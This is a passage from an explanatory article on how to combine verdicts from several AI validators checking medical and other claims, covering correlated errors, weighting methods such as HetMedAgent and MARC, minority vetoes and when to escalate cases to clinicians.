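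share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The specialist misses 10% of the unsafe claims (m₁ = 0.10) and the generalist misses 20% (m₂ = 0.20), so the share that both miss is 0.02 + 0.12ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If their misses are uncorrelated, both validators miss 2% of the unsafe claims, or one in 50. The share can't exceed 10%, because the specialist misses only five of the 50, and it reaches 10% only if the generalist misses the same five.

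In that worst case, every flag that only the generalist raises is a false alarm. A hospital that acted on a flag from either agent would catch 45 unsafe claims, the same number the specialist catches alone, and would also get the generalist's extra false alarms.

A more moderate correlation also changes what each combination of verdicts means. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 for both misses and false alarms.

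| Verdicts | Chance of being unsafe, independent errors | Chance of being unsafe, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| Only the specialist flags | 18.2% | 28.3% |
| Only the generalist flags | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Neither flags | 0.13% | 0.35% |

Agreement becomes weaker evidence, whether the validators agree to flag or to accept. A lone flag from the specialist becomes stronger evidence because the generalist now shares many of the specialist's false alarms, so fewer of the specialist's lone flags are false. The generalist's lone flags are even weaker evidence than before, and k would have to exceed about 51 to justify acting on them.

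### How correlated are real models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, which suggests that better validators will not also be more independent.

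The 60% can't go straight into the formula, though, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Two validators that wrongly accept the same claim always agree, so the formula instead requires a measure of how often their mistakes fall on the same claims. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between nine models' errors. In the example here, that correlation would raise the number of unsafe claims that both validators miss from one to 3.3 out of 50.

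The same study gives a formula for how many independent votes n correlated judges are worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Two validators whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 count as 1.4 independent votes. Nine count as 2.2, and adding more can't raise the total above 2.6. When all nine validators agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

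Other tasks have produced higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in three models' forecasts, while human forecasters usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

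A popular remedy is to pair models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, using probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal numbers. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often each checker errs matters at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate validator may be a better choice than one from a different company.

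Different models still catch some errors. In Agarwal's search for software flaws, a critic from another model family rejected about five suspected flaws that had survived the earlier reviews, about 3% of all rejections.

None of these studies measured the correlation between a medical or security specialist's errors and a generalist's. A dose calculator probably shares few errors with a language model, while a specialist trained from the same base model as the generalist may share many.

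### Finding the shared mistakes

The safest way to deal with correlation is to count past outcomes instead of multiplying. A hospital can take past claims whose answers it knows, group them by the combination of verdicts the validators gave, and calculate what share of each group was unsafe. Masimov and colleagues did roughly this for one pair of models in their cardiology audit.

When errors are rare, estimating their rate takes many claims. In the example, 1,000 checked claims would include about 139 lone flags from the generalist, only four of them on unsafe claims. The true share of unsafe claims among such flags could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 7%, a range that includes the 4.8% threshold for k = 20. Checking 1,000 of the generalist's lone flags would narrow the range to about 2–4%, which is below the threshold, but collecting that many would take roughly 7,000 incoming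 claims.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A tester separately gives both validators a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both validators accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset.

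The check can't detect errors when the validators' wrong answers are consistent with each other. For example, two validators using the same outdated guideline would reject a correct dose and accept the statement that it is too high.

### What the proposed methods use as evidence

Researchers have proposed several methods for combining verdicts. The methods differ mainly in how they decide which validators get more weight, and in whether they require a set of claims with known answers.

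| Method | What earns more weight | Known answers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| HetMedAgent | Confident wording and agreement with other specialists | No |
| MARC | Consistency with one's own reasoning | No |
| Learned trust | Past performance | Yes, for each domain |
| Dawid and Skene's method | A reliability estimated from the pattern of agreement | No, but it needs at least three validators |
| Minority veto | Nothing, since a few flags are enough | Yes, to choose the number of flags |

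### Giving less weight to the dissenter

HetMedAgent is the system in which Wang and colleagues combined specialist models for electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound with a general model. It gives each specialist a weight:

weight = confidence × (1 − conflict), scaled so that the weights add up to 1

Confidence is the average probability that the specialist assigned to each word or part of a word as it wrote its finding. Conflict measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the finding differs in meaning from the other specialists' findings. The general model receives the weights as notes beside the findings and makes the decision.

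Suppose three specialists are equally confident and two of them agree. If the two have conflict scores of 0.25 and the dissenter has 0.45, the dissenter's weight falls from 33% to 27%. This would be sensible if dissent usually meant a mistake, and *CoEval* (2026) gives some support for the idea. Adding three broken judges to its panel lowered the correlation between the panel's average score and the truth from 0.238 to 0.126. Weighting each judge by its agreement with the others brought it back to 0.228.

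But a specialist is meant to catch what others miss. In the example with a 5% base rate, suppose two generalists accept a claim and the specialist flags it. Even if all their errors were independent, the claim would have a 5.0% chance of being unsafe, which is just enough to act on if k is 20. If the two generalists always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 18.2%, the same as with one generalist. In both cases, a method that discounts dissent wrongly pushes the decision toward accepting the claim.

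The experiments on HetMedAgent can't show whether the discount helps, because the main tests used only two specialists. Two specialists differ from each other by the same amount, so their conflict scores cancel out and confidence alone sets the weights. Those weights raised the system's average chance of ranking a higher-risk patient above a lower-risk one from 0.777 to 0.798. Swapping the two specialists' weights lowered it to 0.758, so the weights do affect the general model's output, and wrong ones can do harm.

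Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measure reflects how predictable the wording was, not whether the finding is clinically correct. A specialist that always reports a normal heart rhythm in the same words could get a high weight even when it is wrong.

### Checking a validator against itself

Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, describes MARC, which weighs each specialist by how consistent it is with itself. The specialist first gives an answer, its reasoning and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then writes four questions about facts in its reasoning and answers each one twice, with and without the reasoning in front of it. The score is:

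score = confidence × (1 − share of questions with inconsistent answers)

A specialist with a confidence of 0.9 and one inconsistent pair out of four scores 0.675. MARC adds up the scores behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Three hesitant specialists who each score 0.3 would therefore narrowly outvote one consistent specialist who scores 0.85.

Martinez tested MARC on exam questions that had divided its four specialists, all of which were the same small general model with different role instructions. On 250 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.355 for a single specialist to 0.091 for the full system. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 59.2%.

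Average confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.57, close to the system's accuracy, but a small gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't make the scores useful for choosing between answers. A system that reported 59% for every answer would have almost no gap, yet its scores would all be the same. The scores help resolve a disagreement only if they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence 63% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

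On 250 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which rely more on memorised facts, the consistency check lowered the team's accuracy from 46.8% to 44.0%. A model that has learned a false fact can repeat it consistently, with or without its reasoning in view. MARC also judges consistency by counting shared words, so it can wrongly count a rewording as a contradiction. MARC took about seven times as long as a single specialist.

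In *TAGS*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to one generalist and one specialist, with a scorer that rates the consistency of the two agents' reasoning. They report that the whole system raised GPT-4o's accuracy on medical questions by 13.8%, but the system also retrieves worked examples, so the gain may not come from the scorer.

### Trust based on past performance

The most direct approach is to trust validators that have been right before. Another is to have validators argue and let a judge decide. In *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate*, Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz (2025) gave one agent access to the Mayo Clinic's website and another access to WebMD, a health site for the public. The agents debated whether a medical note contained an error, and a judge that saw only their arguments decided. The system was correct on 78.8% of 500 notes, compared with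 72.6% and 70.2% for single agents with one website each.

The paper's abstract mentions using each agent's performance to develop "situation-specific trust models", but the researchers report no separate test of them. Their results do show why an agent's record in one specialty shouldn't determine how much it is trusted in another. The system correctly judged 83.0% of notes in emergency medicine but 73.6% in obstetrics and gynaecology, where it mistook normal changes in pregnancy for signs of illness.

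Overall accuracy is also a poor basis for trust when unsound claims are rare. The specialist in the example judges 94.8% of claims correctly. Since 95% of claims are sound, a validator that accepts everything would score 95%, and trust based on accuracy would slightly favour it even though it catches no errors. Each validator needs separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, which together give one likelihood ratio for its flags and another for its acceptances.

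Estimating those figures requires many checked claims. At a base rate of 5%, 200 claims from one domain would contain about ten unsafe ones. If a validator caught nine of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. Hospitals also tend to check only the claims that a validator flagged, which reveals how many flags were false but not how many unsafe claims the validator accepted. To estimate sensitivity, someone has to check a random sample of accepted claims too, and repeat this when a company updates its model.

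### Estimating reliability without known answers

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how reliable several observers are when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to validators, it works like this:

1. Guess which claims are unsafe, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each validator's sensitivity and specificity.
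3. Use those figures and the likelihood-ratio rule to recalculate the probability that each claim is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The method alone can't settle a dispute between one specialist and one generalist. Two validators produce four combinations of verdicts, and because the four shares add up to 100%, they provide only three independent numbers. The method has to estimate five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each validator. Three validators provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

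The method also assumes that validators' errors are independent given the true answer, so if several validators share a mistake, it treats their agreement as a sign of reliability. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the method scored 70.7% on one dataset, below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote. Its best result, on another dataset, closed only 10.5% of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would have achieved. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy did no better, so the main obstacle was the correlation between the judges' errors.

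Ten agents confirmed a false flaw in OpenSSL, which shows how misleading it can be to assume that verdicts are independent. If the confirmations had been independent, and each five times as likely for a real flaw as for a false one, together they would have multiplied the odds that the flaw was real by almost ten million. Any method that estimates reliability from agreement would have rated all ten agents as reliable and the one test that refuted them as unreliable.

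Newer methods fix some of the weaknesses. *AGORA* (2026) combines judges' scores on several qualities at once, and reports that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. It also warns that its own method still inherits any bias that all the judges share. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), a weak enough model can get a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it chose. That makes sense for a model that is usually wrong, but if most of a panel shares an error, a specialist that keeps correcting it could appear to be usually wrong too.

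No weighting can help when every validator accepts an unsafe claim. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves more generally that a rule that picks one model's answer can't be right when all the models are wrong. Only new evidence, such as a test or a document that none of the validators had, can correct the verdict.

### Letting a minority veto

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general models as judges of AI-written feedback on school students' programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. When nearly every validator is biased towards acceptance, a majority vote is too. The researchers therefore rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 models judged it invalid.

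| Rule | Invalid feedback caught | Valid feedback kept |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 19.2% | not reported |
| Four flags out of 14 | 30.9% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.5% | 83.8% |

The veto caught more invalid feedback than the majority vote did, but still missed over two thirds of it. It also caught less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest single model. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that rate, Gemini alone would be the better choice if a miss did more than about 6.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the veto would be better below that ratio.

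The best number of flags depends on the validators, the base rate and k, so the researchers needed human-labelled examples to settle on four. The rule also treats a missing verdict as an acceptance. This made it robust in this study, where most feedback was valid and 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. In a hospital, a validator that crashed would count as having approved the prescription.

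With one specialist and one generalist, a minority veto means acting when either one flags a claim. In the example, this rule suits a k above 34, but only if the two validators' misses don't overlap much.

Jain and colleagues also used human-labelled examples to correct for the validators' bias. This estimates what share of a model's output is valid, and doesn't identify which items are wrong. It can still help to weigh verdicts, because the same reasoning gives the base rate:

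base rate = (share of claims flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is one minus the specificity. In the example, the specialist flags 9.25% of all claims, which implies a base rate of 5%. If a new AI assistant starts writing the prescriptions and the share flagged by the specialist rises to 13.5%, the base rate has probably doubled to 10%. If only the generalist flags a claim, the chance that it is unsafe is then 5.9%, which is high enough to act on if k is 20. This assumes that the specialist checks the new assistant's prescriptions as accurately as the old one's, which a hospital would have to test.

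### When to send a claim to a person

Disagreement by itself isn't a sufficient reason to ask a person, because some disagreements are hardly worth the time. Let r be the cost of a review, as a fraction of the cost of a false alarm. Accepting a claim costs p × k on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when it costs less than either, so p has to lie between two limits:

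r / k < p < 1 − r

If k is 20 and a review is half as bad as a false alarm, a person should review any claim with a 2.5% to 50% chance of being unsafe. In the original example, that range includes both kinds of disagreement. If a review is 70% as bad as a false alarm, the lower limit rises to 3.5%. The hospital should then review claims that only the specialist flagged and accept those that only the generalist flagged, which means about 49 reviews per 1,000 claims instead of 189. The range narrows further if reviewers make mistakes.

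HetMedAgent instead sends a case to a clinician when its uncertainty score is above 0.5. The score is the average of three numbers: one minus the highest confidence among the specialists, the average conflict between the specialists, and how poorly the steps of the general model's reasoning fit together. The system sent 114 of 613 cases to a clinician and did worse on them than on the rest, so the score does pick out difficult cases.

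However, conflict can add at most a third to the uncertainty score, so even complete disagreement can't trigger a review by itself. One very confident specialist also lowers the score, whether or not that specialist is right. The score also ignores severity, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a possible heart attack must reach the same level of uncertainty as a minor finding before a clinician reviews it.

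The system can also adjust its threshold, raising it by 0.001 whenever a clinician accepts an escalated decision and lowering it by 0.001 whenever the clinician changes one. In a simulation that used the known answers in place of a clinician, this cut the number of reviews from 114 to 97. But with equal steps, the threshold keeps rising until clinicians change half of the decisions they see. A hospital with a k of 20 should want reviews even when clinicians change far fewer than half. If each downward step were 20 times as large as each upward step, the threshold would stop rising when clinicians changed one in every 21 decisions they reviewed, or 4.8%, the same figure as the threshold for acting on a flag.

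Even then, the threshold would change only in response to cases that a clinician saw. If the system accepts an unsafe claim with low uncertainty, nobody corrects it and the threshold stays the same. A hospital would need to send clinicians a random sample of low-uncertainty cases as well, and use the mistakes they find to lower the threshold.
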